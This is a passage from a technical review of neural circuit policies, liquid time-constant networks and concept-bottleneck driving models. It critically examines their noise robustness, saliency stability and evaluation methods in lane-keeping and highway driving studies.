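With a chemical synapse, the time constant varies with the input, so a network of these units is called a liquid time-constant network (LTC). The synapse also limits how far an extreme input can push the unit. The classic CT-RNN, which Farsang's group showed to be a network of electrical synapses, also caps its summed input, so this second difference is smaller in practice than in the table. The CT-RNN's time constants, however, stay fixed after training.

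A long time constant makes a unit average over recent frames, which smooths out noise but also delays the response. A unit with a time constant of 0.2 seconds lags about 0.2 seconds behind a steadily changing input, and a car at 30 metres per second covers 6 metres in that time. In a small network that parked a robot, Hasani saw the noise fade between the input units and the output, but the output also lagged.

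A chemical synapse has four trained parameters (g, a, b and e), while an electrical synapse has only g. *On the benefits of biophysical synapses* (2023) notes that an LTC can therefore hold considerably more parameters in the same number of units. Comparing networks with equal numbers of units favours the LTC, and Farsang's group ran a second comparison with equal numbers of parameters.

### The four layers of a neural circuit policy

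A neural circuit policy (NCP) arranges its units in four layers. Sensory neurons receive features from the convolutional layers that process the camera image. The sensory neurons feed interneurons, which feed command neurons, which feed a motor neuron whose value sets the steering. Signals pass only forwards, except among the command neurons, whose connections to one another give the network its memory.

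The designer sets roughly how many synapses each unit gets. A program then picks the connections between neighbouring layers at random and makes each one excitatory or inhibitory with equal probability. If a unit ends up with no inputs, the program adds them. The worm *C. elegans* inspired the layered plan, but the individual connections don't copy the worm's.

The 2020 network had 12 interneurons, 6 command neurons and 1 motor neuron. These 19 control neurons received 32 image features and had 253 synapses. In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Hasani said that the role of every cell in any driving decision could be identified. That can apply only to the control neurons. Hasani's thesis gives them 1,065 trainable parameters, compared with 79,420 in the convolutional layers that precede them. About 99% of the trainable parameters therefore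 belong to an ordinary image network whose features have no identified roles.

### The 2020 test on a real track

The 2020 study compared the NCP with three larger networks: an LSTM, a CT-RNN and a convolutional network without memory. The researchers measured open-loop error on recordings from public roads around Boston, then retrained the networks on 94 minutes of driving on the private track and tested them there. Hasani's thesis gives the fullest account of the comparison.

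| Network | Parameters after the convolutional layers | Squared error, Boston roads | Validation error, private track |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 24,897 | 3.17 ± 3.85 | 3.70 |
| NCP | 1,065 | 3.22 ± 3.92 | 5.09 |
| CT-RNN | 6,273 | 3.43 ± 4.55 | 4.62 |
| Convolutional, no memory | not separated | 4.28 ± 4.63 | 6.44 |

The LSTM did best on both sets of recordings. Its lead over the NCP was substantial on the private track, but on the Boston roads it was much smaller than the spread between test sets.

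In the closed-loop test, each network steered the car for five laps with clean images and two laps at each noise variance (0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, on pixel values from 0 to 1). Whenever the car left the road, the safety driver steered it back and recorded a crash, so one lap could include several crashes.

As the noise increased, the NCP left the road least, and its saliency maps had the highest structural similarity (SSIM) to the maps for clean images. Hasani presents both results as charts, without a table of values. In two examples at the highest noise level, the LSTM and the convolutional network drove off the road where the NCP and the CT-RNN stayed on it. One of the two networks that drove off had the lowest open-loop error of all the networks.

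Hasani's explanation is that the LSTM may learn spurious long-range patterns, because it can retain information for a long time while lane keeping depends only on the last few seconds. This is plausible in general but fits the experiment poorly, because the recurrent networks trained on 16-frame sequences, which last only about half a second. The LSTM's state, which builds up over a whole lap, may instead have drifted to values that never occurred in training. The researchers knew of this risk and limited the states of the LSTM and CT-RNN to a range of −5 to 5.

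The small number of laps also limits the evidence. Hasani reports two noisy laps per level in the text but three in the chart's caption. Repeated crashes at the same difficult bend would count separately, although they would add little information beyond the first.

The comparison also changed several things at once, since the NCP differed from the LSTM in its type of unit, number of units and wiring. In offline tests, a fully connected NCP and a randomly wired one had errors of 5.18 and 5.19, much higher than the standard NCP's 3.22. But neither of these variants drove the car, nor did the 19-unit versions of the LSTM and CT-RNN.

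The researchers also trained the NCP's convolutional layers with a learning rate of 0.000025, one-twentieth of the rate for the other networks. VisualBackProp computes its saliency maps from the convolutional layers alone, so the NCP's more stable maps could come partly from the lower learning rate, regardless of what the 19 neurons contributed.

Even in this study, the measures did not fully agree. Hasani judged the CT-RNN's saliency maps inconsistent and easily changed by lighting, yet the CT-RNN stayed on the road in both published crash examples. The convolutional network crashed in both, although its activity was much simpler than the CT-RNN's.

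### Separating the wiring from the synapses

Farsang and colleagues trained LTC and CT-RNN units, each in NCP wiring and in a fully connected network, on the same summer and winter recordings. This was meant to separate two of the differences that the 2020 comparison had combined, unit type and wiring. In the tables below, "chemical" means LTC units, "electrical" means CT-RNN units, and the number in each label is the unit count.

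| Network | Synapses | Parameters | Open-loop error | Error weighted towards bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical NCP-19 | 444 | 1,833 | 0.173 ± 0.021 | 0.011 ± 0.001 |
| Chemical full-19 | 1,577 | 6,365 | 0.200 ± 0.027 | 0.010 ± 0.001 |
| Electrical NCP-19 | 444 | 482 | 0.174 ± 0.012 | 0.015 ± 0.002 |
| Electrical NCP-64 | 1,700 | 1,828 | 0.163 ± 0.017 | 0.012 ± 0.002 |
| Electrical full-64 | 8,192 | 8,320 | 0.219 ± 0.015 | 0.018 ± 0.002 |

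The two 19-unit NCPs have identical wiring, so comparing them isolates the effect of synapse type. The chemical NCP-19 and the electrical NCP-64 have almost the same number of parameters, so comparing them is a fairer test of what each type of synapse can do with the same capacity to learn.

The next table gives each network's crash rate in VISTA, out of 125 runs per condition.

| Network | Clean, summer | Clean, winter | Variance 0.1, summer | Variance 0.1, winter | Variance 0.2, summer | Variance 0.2, winter |
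|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical NCP-19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Chemical full-19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Electrical NCP-19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Electrical NCP-64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Electrical full-64 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.25 |

The clearest result is that wiring affected how often the electrical networks crashed. With 64 units and the stronger noise, the fully connected version crashed in 68% of summer runs and the NCP version in 5%, a difference that chance can't explain. However, the NCP has fewer than a quarter as many parameters, so the benefit could come from having fewer connections rather than from the four layers. Testing a randomly wired network with 1,700 synapses would have distinguished between these explanations.

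The effect of wiring is uncertain for the chemical networks. The crash rate was 11% with NCP wiring and 18% with full connections, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in six.

The effect of synapse type on crashes depends on whether the networks compared have equal numbers of units or equal numbers of parameters. With 19 units in the same wiring, the chemical version crashed less in both seasons. In winter it crashed about once and the electrical version about ten times, a difference that would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. With equal numbers of parameters, this advantage disappears. In summer the electrical NCP-64 crashed about 6 times and the chemical NCP-19 about 14 times, while in winter the electrical network crashed about 4 times and the chemical one about once. Neither difference is large enough to show which type crashes less. Farsang's group concluded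 that chemical synapses lead to more robust behaviour, but its crash results support this only for networks with the same number of units.

These probabilities assume that the runs are independent. The group trained five copies of each network for the open-loop comparison but doesn't say how it divided the 125 runs among the copies. If most of the runs came from one copy, luck in training could account for part of a gap between networks.

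The smoothness results below are Lipschitz constants of the predicted road curvature, multiplied by 1,000. Lower values mean smoother predictions, and "noisy" means noise with a variance of 0.1.

| Network | Clean, summer | Clean, winter | Noisy, summer | Noisy, winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical NCP-19 | 8.1 ± 2.8 | 8.7 ± 3.1 | 11.5 ± 2.8 | 11.3 ± 3.6 |
| Chemical full-19 | 7.6 ± 2.2 | 10.1 ± 4.5 | 12.4 ± 2.8 | 12.6 ± 4.1 |
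| Electrical NCP-19 | 10.7 ± 9.7 | 15.0 ± 9.8 | 14.3 ± 9.3 | 17.2 ± 9.2 |
| Electrical NCP-64 | 10.9 ± 6.7 | 12.4 ± 7.0 | 12.4 ± 6.0 | 14.8 ± 7.0 |
| Electrical full-64 | 7.6 ± 2.9 | 10.7 ± 8.9 | 12.6 ± 3.3 | 12.2 ± 4.9 |

Among the NCPs, the chemical version drove more smoothly in every condition. But smooth output doesn't ensure that the car follows the road. The fully connected electrical network tied for the smoothest clean driving in summer, yet it crashed far more than any other network.

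The next table gives the average correlation between the units' activity and the road, and the similarity between the paths driven with clean images and those driven with noisy images (variance 0.1).

| Network | Activity, summer | Activity, winter | Path similarity, summer | Path similarity, winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical NCP-19 | 0.662 | 0.636 | 0.971 | 0.980 |
| Chemical full-19 | 0.661 | 0.698 | 0.967 | 0.976 |
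| Electrical NCP-19 | 0.649 | 0.630 | 0.964 | 0.968 |
| Electrical NCP-64 | 0.568 | 0.524 | 0.962 | 0.967 |
| Electrical full-64 | 0.395 | 0.321 | 0.911 | 0.970 |

NCP wiring has no consistent effect on activity in the chemical networks but a large effect in the electrical networks. The two 64-unit networks provide the best evidence because they are the same size, so their averages are comparable. NCP wiring raised the correlation from 0.395 to 0.568 in summer and from 0.321 to 0.524 in winter.

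Farsang's group published its SSIM scores as a chart. The chemical NCP-19 had the most stable saliency maps, which the group described as nearly identical with and without noise.

### Whether the measures agree

If activity, smoothness and crashes all reflected one underlying quality, they would put the five networks in a similar order. The table below gives the rank correlation between each measure and the crash rate at variance 0.2, calculated from the results above. I used variance 0.2 because four of the networks never crashed under lighter noise. A value of 1 means the measure ranks the networks exactly from fewest crashes to most, and −1 means the reverse.

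| Measure | Agreement with crashes, summer | Agreement with crashes, winter |
|---|---|---|
| Activity correlation | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Smoothness, clean | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| Smoothness, noisy | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Path similarity | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Open-loop error | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Open-loop error weighted towards bends | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Most of the disagreement between the measures in summer comes from the electrical NCP-64. It crashed least of all the networks in heavy noise but ranked fourth of five for activity correlation, which measures how well a network's units track the road.

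The fully connected electrical network, by contrast, raises the correlations in the table because it came last for both activity and crashes in both seasons. Among the other four networks, the correlation between activity and crashes falls to −0.2 in summer and 0.6 in winter. The activity measure thus identified the one clearly bad network but was a poor guide to the rest.

Open-loop error, a much simpler measure, agreed with the crash rates about as well as activity did. This weakens the argument that internal activity adds information about robustness. It also seems to conflict with the 2020 result, in which the LSTM had the lowest open-loop error but drove badly under noise. However, the 2020 study compared very different kinds of network, while all five here are continuous-time networks with the same convolutional layer design. Open-loop error may be a better indicator of robustness when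 the networks are this similar.

Five networks are too few for firm conclusions in either direction. Chance would produce a correlation of 0.9 or stronger, positive or negative, about one time in twelve. The table is better evidence against a close, reliable link between the measures than for any particular ranking of them, because the correlation for smoothness changes sign between summer and winter, which would not happen if the link were close.

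The SSIM chart doesn't resolve the question. The network with the most stable maps ranked second on crashes in summer and first in winter, but chance could easily have changed those rankings.

### Nine kinds of recurrent unit

For *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, Farsang and Grosu dropped NCP wiring and asked whether a better unit could make a fully connected network interpretable. They tested nine kinds of unit, with 19 units in each network and three training runs for each kind. Four were new or recent designs with "liquid capacitance". In a circuit, capacitance determines how much charge it takes to change a voltage, so a unit with variable capacitance can change its own speed:

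dh/dt = ε × (−S(f) h + T(u) e)

Here h is the unit's state, e is its resting value, and T is a function that keeps its result between −1 and 1. The terms f and u are sums over the unit's inputs. The factor ε comes from another weighted sum of inputs, w, and a constant k:

ε = S(w + k) − S(w − k)

The unit settles where the expression in the outer brackets is zero, so ε affects how quickly it settles but not where. If k is 2, ε is 0.76 when w is 0 and 0.12 when w is 4. An extreme w therefore slows the unit to less than a sixth of its normal speed, which might stop a brief burst of noise from changing the state much.

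In liquid-capacitance (LC) units, which extend the CT-RNN, f is a constant. In liquid-resistance liquid-capacitance (LRC) units, which extend the LTC, f also varies with the inputs, so two mechanisms adjust the speed. Both types came in one version that applies the same activation function to all of a unit's outgoing synapses and another that learns a separate function for each synapse.

| Unit | Activity, summer | Activity, winter | Open-loop error | Error weighted towards bends |
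|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.450 | 0.434 | 0.145 | 0.011 |
| GRU | 0.395 | 0.368 | 0.146 | 0.012 |
| MGU (a simplified GRU) | 0.383 | 0.411 | 0.145 | 0.013 |
| CT-RNN | 0.390 | 0.315 | 0.218 | 0.018 |
| LTC | 0.666 | 0.662 | 0.181 | 0.010 |
| LC, one function per unit | 0.477 | 0.428 | 0.173 | 0.015 |
| LC, one function per synapse | 0.462 | 0.533 | 0.163 | 0.015 |
| LRC, one function per unit | 0.652 | 0.693 | 0.139 | 0.011 |
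| LRC, one function per synapse | 0.645 | 0.766 | 0.142 | 0.011 |

Farsang and Grosu's caption overstates the advantage of the two LRC units when it puts their correlations more than 1.5 times higher than those of the other models. In summer the older LTC scored slightly higher than both LRC units, and even the LSTM was within a factor of 1.5 of them. In winter the better LRC unit scored 1.16 times as high as the LTC. The LTC result is unlikely to be a fluke, because the fully connected LTC in the 2024 study scored nearly the same, 0.661 in summer and 0.698 in winter.

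Pairs of units that differ in few respects show what each mechanism contributes.

| Change | Effect on activity, summer | Effect on activity, winter |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical to chemical synapses (CT-RNN to LTC) | +0.276 | +0.347 |
| Adding liquid capacitance to the CT-RNN | +0.087 | +0.113 |
| Adding liquid capacitance to the LTC | −0.021 | +0.104 |
| Separate function per synapse, LC | −0.015 | +0.105 |
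| Separate function per synapse, LRC | −0.007 | +0.073 |

Chemical synapses had by far the largest effect. Liquid capacitance and separate activation functions helped the LTC and LRC networks only in winter. The LTC reached the same summer correlation without liquid capacitance, which Farsang and Grosu describe as essential for learning interpretable networks. The winter gains may be real, but they need repeating because there were three training runs per unit and the standard deviations were between 0.24 and 0.32. Most of that spread probably reflects differences between the units within a network.

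The correlations in this study are with the network's own predictions, so a high score doesn't guarantee accurate driving. The unit with the highest summer correlation, the LTC, also had the second-highest open-loop error of the nine. Across all nine, the rank correlation between activity and low open-loop error was only about 0.1 in summer and 0.5 in winter. Weighting the error towards bends raises the rank correlation to between 0.6 and 0.7, as expected if the activity measure mostly detects units that respond to bends.

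Under noise, the LRC networks' saliency maps changed least, while the LC networks' maps were about as stable as those of the LSTM, GRU and MGU. The maps show only the convolutional layers, so this result means that the convolutional layers trained with LRC units were less sensitive to noise. The comparison used 1,600 image pairs per season but only three trained copies of each network.

The paper gives no crash rates. It used closed-loop drives to record the units' activity, and its noise tests examined only the maps. It therefore offers evidence of how stable the explanations are under noise, but doesn't test how the networks drive under the same noise. The 2024 results give little reason to assume that the network with the most stable maps would also crash least. The LRC networks had the lowest open-loop errors, but they also had more trainable parameters than most of the other networks,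 because the researchers fixed the number of units at 19 rather than the number of parameters.

### What the saliency maps should highlight

All three studies judged by eye whether the networks attended to the right part of the image, but the standard for what counted as right changed. In 2020, Hasani described attention to the road's horizon as the desirable pattern and found that only the NCP had learned it. The thesis treated the LSTM's attention to the roadsides as a weaker strategy. Yet in AIhub's article from the same year, Hasani said that the NCP focused on both the kerb and the horizon, and called this highly desirable.

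By 2024, Farsang and colleagues counted the road and its edges as the relevant areas. Their chemical NCP attended to both in summer but only to the edges in winter. That may be sensible if snow hides the road surface, but an explanation that changes with the season would score low on stability in a test that compared the two seasons.

If the standard for success is chosen after seeing the maps, almost any attention to the road can seem to meet it. Hiding the highlighted regions and measuring the change in steering, as Kim and Canny did, would be a stronger test. Neither Hasani's account of the 2020 test nor the two later papers report such an experiment.

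### Evidence from other tasks and other groups

Grosu worked on all three studies, Lechner and Hasani on the first two, and Farsang on the last two. Shared methods make the results easier to compare, but a flaw in the recordings, the simulator or the choice of measures could affect all three studies. In every test, the network's task was to steer along a road at a speed that was either constant or outside its control. No test required a network to yield, stop or choose between routes.

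Some of the same researchers moved from cars to drones. In *Causal Navigation by Continuous-time Neural Networks* (2021), Vorbach, Hasani and colleagues trained networks to fly a drone towards a red cube. VisualBackProp maps showed the NCP attending to the cube, while an LSTM and two other recurrent networks did not. It is clearer where a network should attend in this task than in lane-keeping, because the drone has to fly towards the cube.

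Other groups have built on the networks without repeating the comparison. *Brain-Inspired Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) took the idea that the brain's two halves divide their work and applied it to driving with NCPs, first in Udacity's simulator and then on real recordings from comma.ai.

*Neuronal Attention Circuit (NAC) for Representation Learning* (2025) describes tests of a related, attention-based unit on lane-keeping in the Udacity simulator and in CarRacing, a simple game seen from above. The robustness test changed the colour and texture of the CarRacing background but not the track. The paper attributes the unit's better results to an effect like a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and suppresses fast ones. This matches the smoothing that a long time constant should produce. This smoothing would not help in the same way against fog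 or a permanent change of colour, because neither varies quickly from frame to frame.

A follow-up, *Neuronal Stochastic Attention Circuit (NSAC) for Probabilistic Representation Learning* (2026), comes closer to a joint assessment. It reports closed-loop CarRacing tests, Grad-CAM saliency maps, and success rates over 10 runs of 10 trials each after changes to the game's colours. Its new unit stayed closest to the centre of the track. The tests apply the same general approach to a different game and saliency method, but they can't confirm the earlier rankings of NCPs, LTCs and LSTMs under camera noise.

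No independent group appears to have repeated the noise tests while measuring crashes, SSIM and activity together. Repeating them should be fairly easy, because the networks are small and *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* links to its code and to the data from its test drives. It would be most useful to train many copies of each network, use the same learning rate for all the convolutional layers, and report crashes and SSIM for every copy. Comparing copies of the same design would then show whether those with more stable maps also tend to stay on the road.

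## Training a model for both kinds of stability

The lane-keeping studies measured stability only after training. Engineers can also train for it by adding a penalty whenever noise changes the network's output or its explanation. This requires comparing explanations automatically, which is easy when each explanation is a list of scores for named concepts.

### Models that predict concepts first

A concept bottleneck model works in two stages. The first, g, turns an image x into scores for a set of named concepts, such as "car ahead" or "wet road". The second, f, computes the output from those scores, so the prediction is f(g(x)). The designer chooses the concept names before training, whereas Motzkus and Bernhard had to search trained planners for units they could name.

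An engineer can change one concept score by hand and see how the output responds. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) compares independent, sequential and joint training of the two stages. The choice affects the model's accuracy and how well such interventions work.

However, a concept's name doesn't guarantee its meaning. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) shows that image classifiers can reach competitive accuracy with random, meaningless "concepts". If a network's internal features vary along only m independent directions, m random mixtures of those features are normally enough to reconstruct them exactly, so the second stage can work as if the bottleneck weren't there. These mixtures are stable whenever the features are, so a stability test wouldn't reveal that they're meaningless either.

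### The Concept Gridlock model

Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Driving through the Concept Gridlock*, built a concept bottleneck for driving. They asked the language model GPT-3.5 for descriptions of traffic scenes and added human-written ones from the NuScenes driving dataset, which gave 643 concepts. CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, turns the camera image into a vector u and each description into a vector v. The concept's score is the cosine of the angle between them:

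score = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A Longformer, a transformer designed for long sequences, takes the scores for up to a minute of driving and predicts the steering angle or the distance to the car ahead.

On Comma2k19, a set of recorded highway commutes in California, the model's average steering error was 0.7, compared with 0.03 for a version that used ordinary image features. Its distance error was lower than that version's, at 0.97 compared with 3.79. Using 100 randomly selected concepts instead of the full set reduced the errors to 0.27 for steering and 0.22 for distance. Echterhoff's group suspects that near-duplicates such as "a pedestrian crossing" and "a pedestrian crossing crosswalk" make the full set harder to use.

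Besides the concepts, the Longformer receives the car's past speed, steering angle and distance to the car ahead, so it could make little use of the concepts and copy the last steering angle. The highest-scoring concepts also may not be the ones that most affect the steering, because the score measures how well a description matches the image.

Even the match between the predicted concepts and the driving scene is loose. Echterhoff's group showed people short clips with three predicted concepts each and asked how many were correct. For the Comma2k19 clips, people answered none 15% of the time, one 32%, two 34% and all three 19%, so on average they judged only about half of the concepts correct.

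### Four conditions for a dependable model

Lai, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *DRIVE*, retrained the Concept Gridlock model to make it more stable. Write g and f for the two stages of the base model, g′ and f′ for the retrained ones, d for a disturbance and D for a measure of difference. DRIVE sets four conditions:

1. The explanation stays close to the base model's: D(g′(x), g(x)) ≤ γ₁.
2. The explanation is stable: D(g′(x), g′(x + d)) ≤ γ₂.
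3. The output stays close to the base model's: D(f′(g(x)), f(g(x))) ≤ γ₃.
4. The output is stable: D(f′(g(x)), f′(g(x + d))) ≤ γ₄.

Each γ is a threshold. The second and fourth conditions must hold for every disturbance up to a set size. The first condition guards against a network that meets the second by giving every image the same concept scores.

As written, the conditions on the output apply f′ to the base model's concept scores, g(x). In a car, f′ would receive the retrained model's scores, g′(x), so the definition doesn't quite cover the complete retrained model. This may only be a notation error.

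A more serious difficulty arises when the base model's explanations are unstable, which is the problem DRIVE is meant to solve. The first condition applies to every input, including noisy ones. If D behaves like an ordinary distance, the first two conditions together imply

D(g(x), g(x + d)) ≤ 2γ₁ + γ₂.

Suppose noise moves the base model's scores by 0.10, and the new model's scores must stay within 0.02 of the base model's both with and without noise. Noise must then move the new model's scores by at least 0.06. Lai's group avoids this conflict between matching the base model and resisting noise by comparing the two models only on undisturbed images during training.

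### Top-k overlap

To measure explanation stability, Lai's group compares the k highest-scoring concepts before and after a disturbance. If T(c) is the set of the top k concepts in a list of scores c, and c′ is the list after the disturbance, then

overlap = |T(c) ∩ T(c′)| / k.

The table gives an invented example with k = 3.

| Concept | Clean score | Noisy score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
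| Highway | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Clear sky | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Bend | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Night | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

The clean top three are "car ahead", "highway" and "clear sky". With noise, "bend" replaces "clear sky", so the overlap is 2/3, or 0.67.

The score is hard to interpret without k, which Lai's group doesn't state. Two random lists of k concepts drawn from the 643 would overlap by k/643 on average, which is 0.02 if k is 10 and 0.16 if k is 100. The measure also ignores meaning. Replacing "a pedestrian crossing" with "a pedestrian crossing crosswalk" lowers the overlap as much as replacing it with "night".

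### The loss and the search for bad disturbances

The training loss adds a penalty for each condition to the ordinary prediction error:

loss = prediction error + 100 (L₁ + L₂) + 0.01 (L₃ + L₄)

L₁ and L₂ cover the concepts, and L₃ and L₄ cover the output. The weights differ by a factor of 10,000, but the typical sizes of the penalties may differ by as much, so the weights alone don't show which terms matter most.

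Training works by following slopes, and top-k overlap has no useful slope. A small change in a score usually leaves the top k unchanged, until two concepts swap places and the overlap jumps. DRIVE therefore substitutes the average change in the scores of the top concepts:

L₂ = [Σ |cᵢ − c′ᵢ| over T(c) + Σ |cᵢ − c′ᵢ| over T(c′)] / 2k

In the example, the clean top three changed by 0.15 in total and the noisy top three by 0.11, so L₂ is 0.26/6, or about 0.043. L₁ has the same form but compares the new model with the base model.

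The substitute and the overlap can give different results. If noise lowered every score by 0.05, the ranking would stay the same and the overlap would be 1, but L₂ would be 0.05. If two concepts were almost tied, a tiny change could swap them and lower the overlap while L₂ stayed near zero. Such ties are probably common because many of the 643 concepts are near-duplicates.

To find disturbances that do the most harm, Lai's group adapts projected gradient descent, a standard method for making networks resist attacks:

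1. Calculate how changing each pixel would affect the four penalties.
2. Move the disturbance a small step in the direction that raises them fastest.
3. If the disturbance exceeds the limit of 0.08, bring it back to the limit.
4. After five steps, update the network to reduce the loss under that disturbance.

The step size is 0.001. In the common version of this method, each step changes a pixel by at most that amount, so five steps from a clean image would change it by at most 0.005, a sixteenth of the limit. Lai's formula also scales each step by the gradient, so the distance may differ. A search this short is still unlikely to find the worst disturbance, and the second and fourth conditions require stability against all disturbances.

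### Results on recorded highway driving

Lai's group used about ten hours of Comma2k19 for training and testing. They added Gaussian noise to the test images or to all the network's weights, or replaced 10% of the concept descriptions with synonyms and retrained the model. The noise figures in the table are standard deviations.

| Disturbance | Steering error, base | Steering error, DRIVE | Distance error, base | Distance error, DRIVE | Overlap, base | Overlap, DRIVE |
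|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.336 | 2.317 | 4.593 | 4.399 | – | – |
| Image noise, 0.08 | 2.574 | 0.667 | 6.260 | 5.868 | 0.336 | 0.489 |
| Image noise, 0.10 | 1.752 | 1.618 | 6.757 | 5.746 | 0.274 | 0.415 |
| 10% of concepts reworded | 3.287 | 2.580 | 6.246 | 5.333 | 0.295 | 0.415 |
| Weight noise, 0.01 | 2.614 | 2.398 | 19.701 | 8.927 | 0.301 | 0.443 |
| Weight noise, 0.02 | 42.622 | 10.372 | 23.507 | 11.428 | 0.325 | 0.453 |

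DRIVE did better than the base model on every measure, so the extra training probably helped. But image noise of 0.08 still changed about half of its top concepts. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this noise is about 20 of 255 brightness steps, a quarter as strong as the lighter noise in Farsang's driving tests.

The weight-noise results show that a model can lose one kind of stability without losing the other. When the noise doubled, the base model's steering error rose from 2.6 to 42.6 and DRIVE's more than quadrupled, yet concept overlap rose slightly for both. Measuring overlap alone would not have revealed that the steering had failed.

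In Echterhoff's design, a concept's score depends only on the image and that concept's own description. Rewording a tenth of the descriptions should therefore leave the other scores and most of the top concepts unchanged, but the base model kept fewer than a third of them. The most likely explanation is that retraining changed how the network turns images into vectors. If so, much of the list of top concepts might have changed even with the original wording. Retraining with the same descriptions and a different random start would test this.

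### A steering error that fell under noise

DRIVE's steering error with image noise of 0.08 was less than a third of its error on clean images. Noise removes information, so an improvement this large needs an explanation. Lai's group suggests that the recordings already contain noise and that DRIVE learns to filter it out. This might explain why DRIVE slightly outperforms the base model on clean images, but not why adding more noise would help.

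Training on disturbed images may have made DRIVE more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, but the base model's error also fell without such training, from 2.336 on clean images to 1.752 with noise of 0.10. Lai's group also trained versions that predict steering and distance together. In these, DRIVE's steering error was 2.291 on clean images and 2.021 with noise of 0.08, while the base model's noisy error was 2.688. DRIVE's error under noise was therefore 25% lower than the base model's, compared with 74% lower in the steering-only version. The figure of 0.667 looks more like chance variation or a fault in the evaluation than a real gain of that size.

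The comparison has other weaknesses. The base model's clean steering error was more than three times the 0.7 that Echterhoff's group reported, although the two groups used different parts of the dataset. DRIVE added 40 rounds of training to the base model's 200, but Lai's group reports no control that spent those 40 rounds on ordinary training or on randomly noisy images. The group also reports no repeated runs. It has released its code, so others could run these checks.

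All the tests are open-loop, and even the past steering angles the model receives come from the recorded human driver. A lower error is therefore weak evidence that a car would drive more safely.

### Which penalties did the work

Lai's group tested the penalties in pairs, with image noise of 0.08.

| Penalties | Steering error | Distance error | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.574 | 6.260 | 0.336 |
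| Concepts only | 1.943 | 6.031 | 0.472 |
| Output only | 0.929 | 5.928 | 0.395 |
| Both | 0.667 | 5.868 | 0.489 |

The concept penalties alone account for nearly 90% of the gain in overlap, and the output penalties alone for about 86% of the fall in steering error. Each pair of penalties also improved the other measure, so training for one kind of stability may bring some of the other. However, the overlap results in this table are more trustworthy than the steering results, because the steering results come from the same steering-only set-up as the suspicious 0.667.

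Lai's group concludes that every penalty is essential, but testing them in pairs can't show this. Either L₁, which keeps the concepts close to the base model's, or L₂, which keeps them stable, might have produced most of the gain in overlap. The first row also matches the base model's earlier results exactly, so it probably isn't a separately trained control.

### Keeping the base model's faults

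Requiring a new model to stay close to a base model makes sense only if the base model is right. If the base model brakes for the wrong reason, DRIVE's first and third conditions penalise the new model for correcting that fault. Motzkus and Bernhard found that learned correlations with no causal basis frequently affected the planners they studied, so base models may have many such faults.

For example, in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) added a concept layer to a real car's finished planner and trained the new version to choose the same paths as the original. The planner receives a list of detected objects, so it isn't strictly end-to-end. In closed-loop simulation, the new version's driving scores differed from the original's by less than 1%.

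On a test course, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The safety driver assumed the cone was the cause, but the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked just before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped at the same place and the concept followed almost the same pattern. The driving and the explanation were both stable, and the explanation pointed to the actual cause, but the car was still stopping for a nonexistent vehicle.

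The same planner also failed to account for cyclists. Its "close to cyclist" concept stayed below 1% as the car approached one, and the planner chose paths that would have hit the cyclist. A separate rule-based system stopped the car. Kenny's group didn't train for stability, but imitating the original planner carried over its faults, and DRIVE's closeness conditions could do much the same.

### Explanations that ignore real changes

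The stability conditions carry a different risk, because a small change to the image can be an important change to the scene. The size of a change can be measured as the square root of the sum of its squared values. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 has a size of about 0.08 × √150,528, or 31. A distant pedestrian might cover 10 by 20 pixels, or 600 values. If removing the pedestrian changed each value by 0.5, that change would have a size of 0.5 × √600, or about 12, which is less than half the size of the noise.

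By this measure, the pedestrian makes less difference than the noise. A model stable against every disturbance of size 31 would have to give nearly the same concept scores with or without the pedestrian.

DRIVE's definition doesn't specify how to measure the size of a perturbation. A limit of 0.08 on each pixel would be safer because it would rule out removing this pedestrian, which changes pixels by 0.5. But someone in dark clothing at night may differ from the background by less than 0.08, and removing that person would then count as noise.

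Random noise almost never looks like a person being removed from the scene, so tests that use it wouldn't reveal this problem. Adding or removing people could reveal it, but those tests need a separate score because top-k overlap counts every change in the top concepts as instability.

### Closed-loop tests of related training methods

More recent work has tested related methods in closed-loop driving. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to training for both kinds of stability. Its model learns by trial and error and estimates how much future reward each action will bring. During training, software finds the pixels that most affect this estimate and blacks out the rest. The model must give the same estimate from the remaining pixels as from the full image, for both ordinary and altered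 images. A penalty also discourages it from choosing different actions when the image has been altered.

Sun's group also derived a limit on how much reward a disturbance can cost:

reward lost ≤ C × (largest difference in action probabilities)

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The constant C can be very large, so the formula is more useful for explaining why stable actions help than for predicting performance. The formula contains only the model's actions, so it gives no reason to expect that stable saliency maps alone would improve driving.

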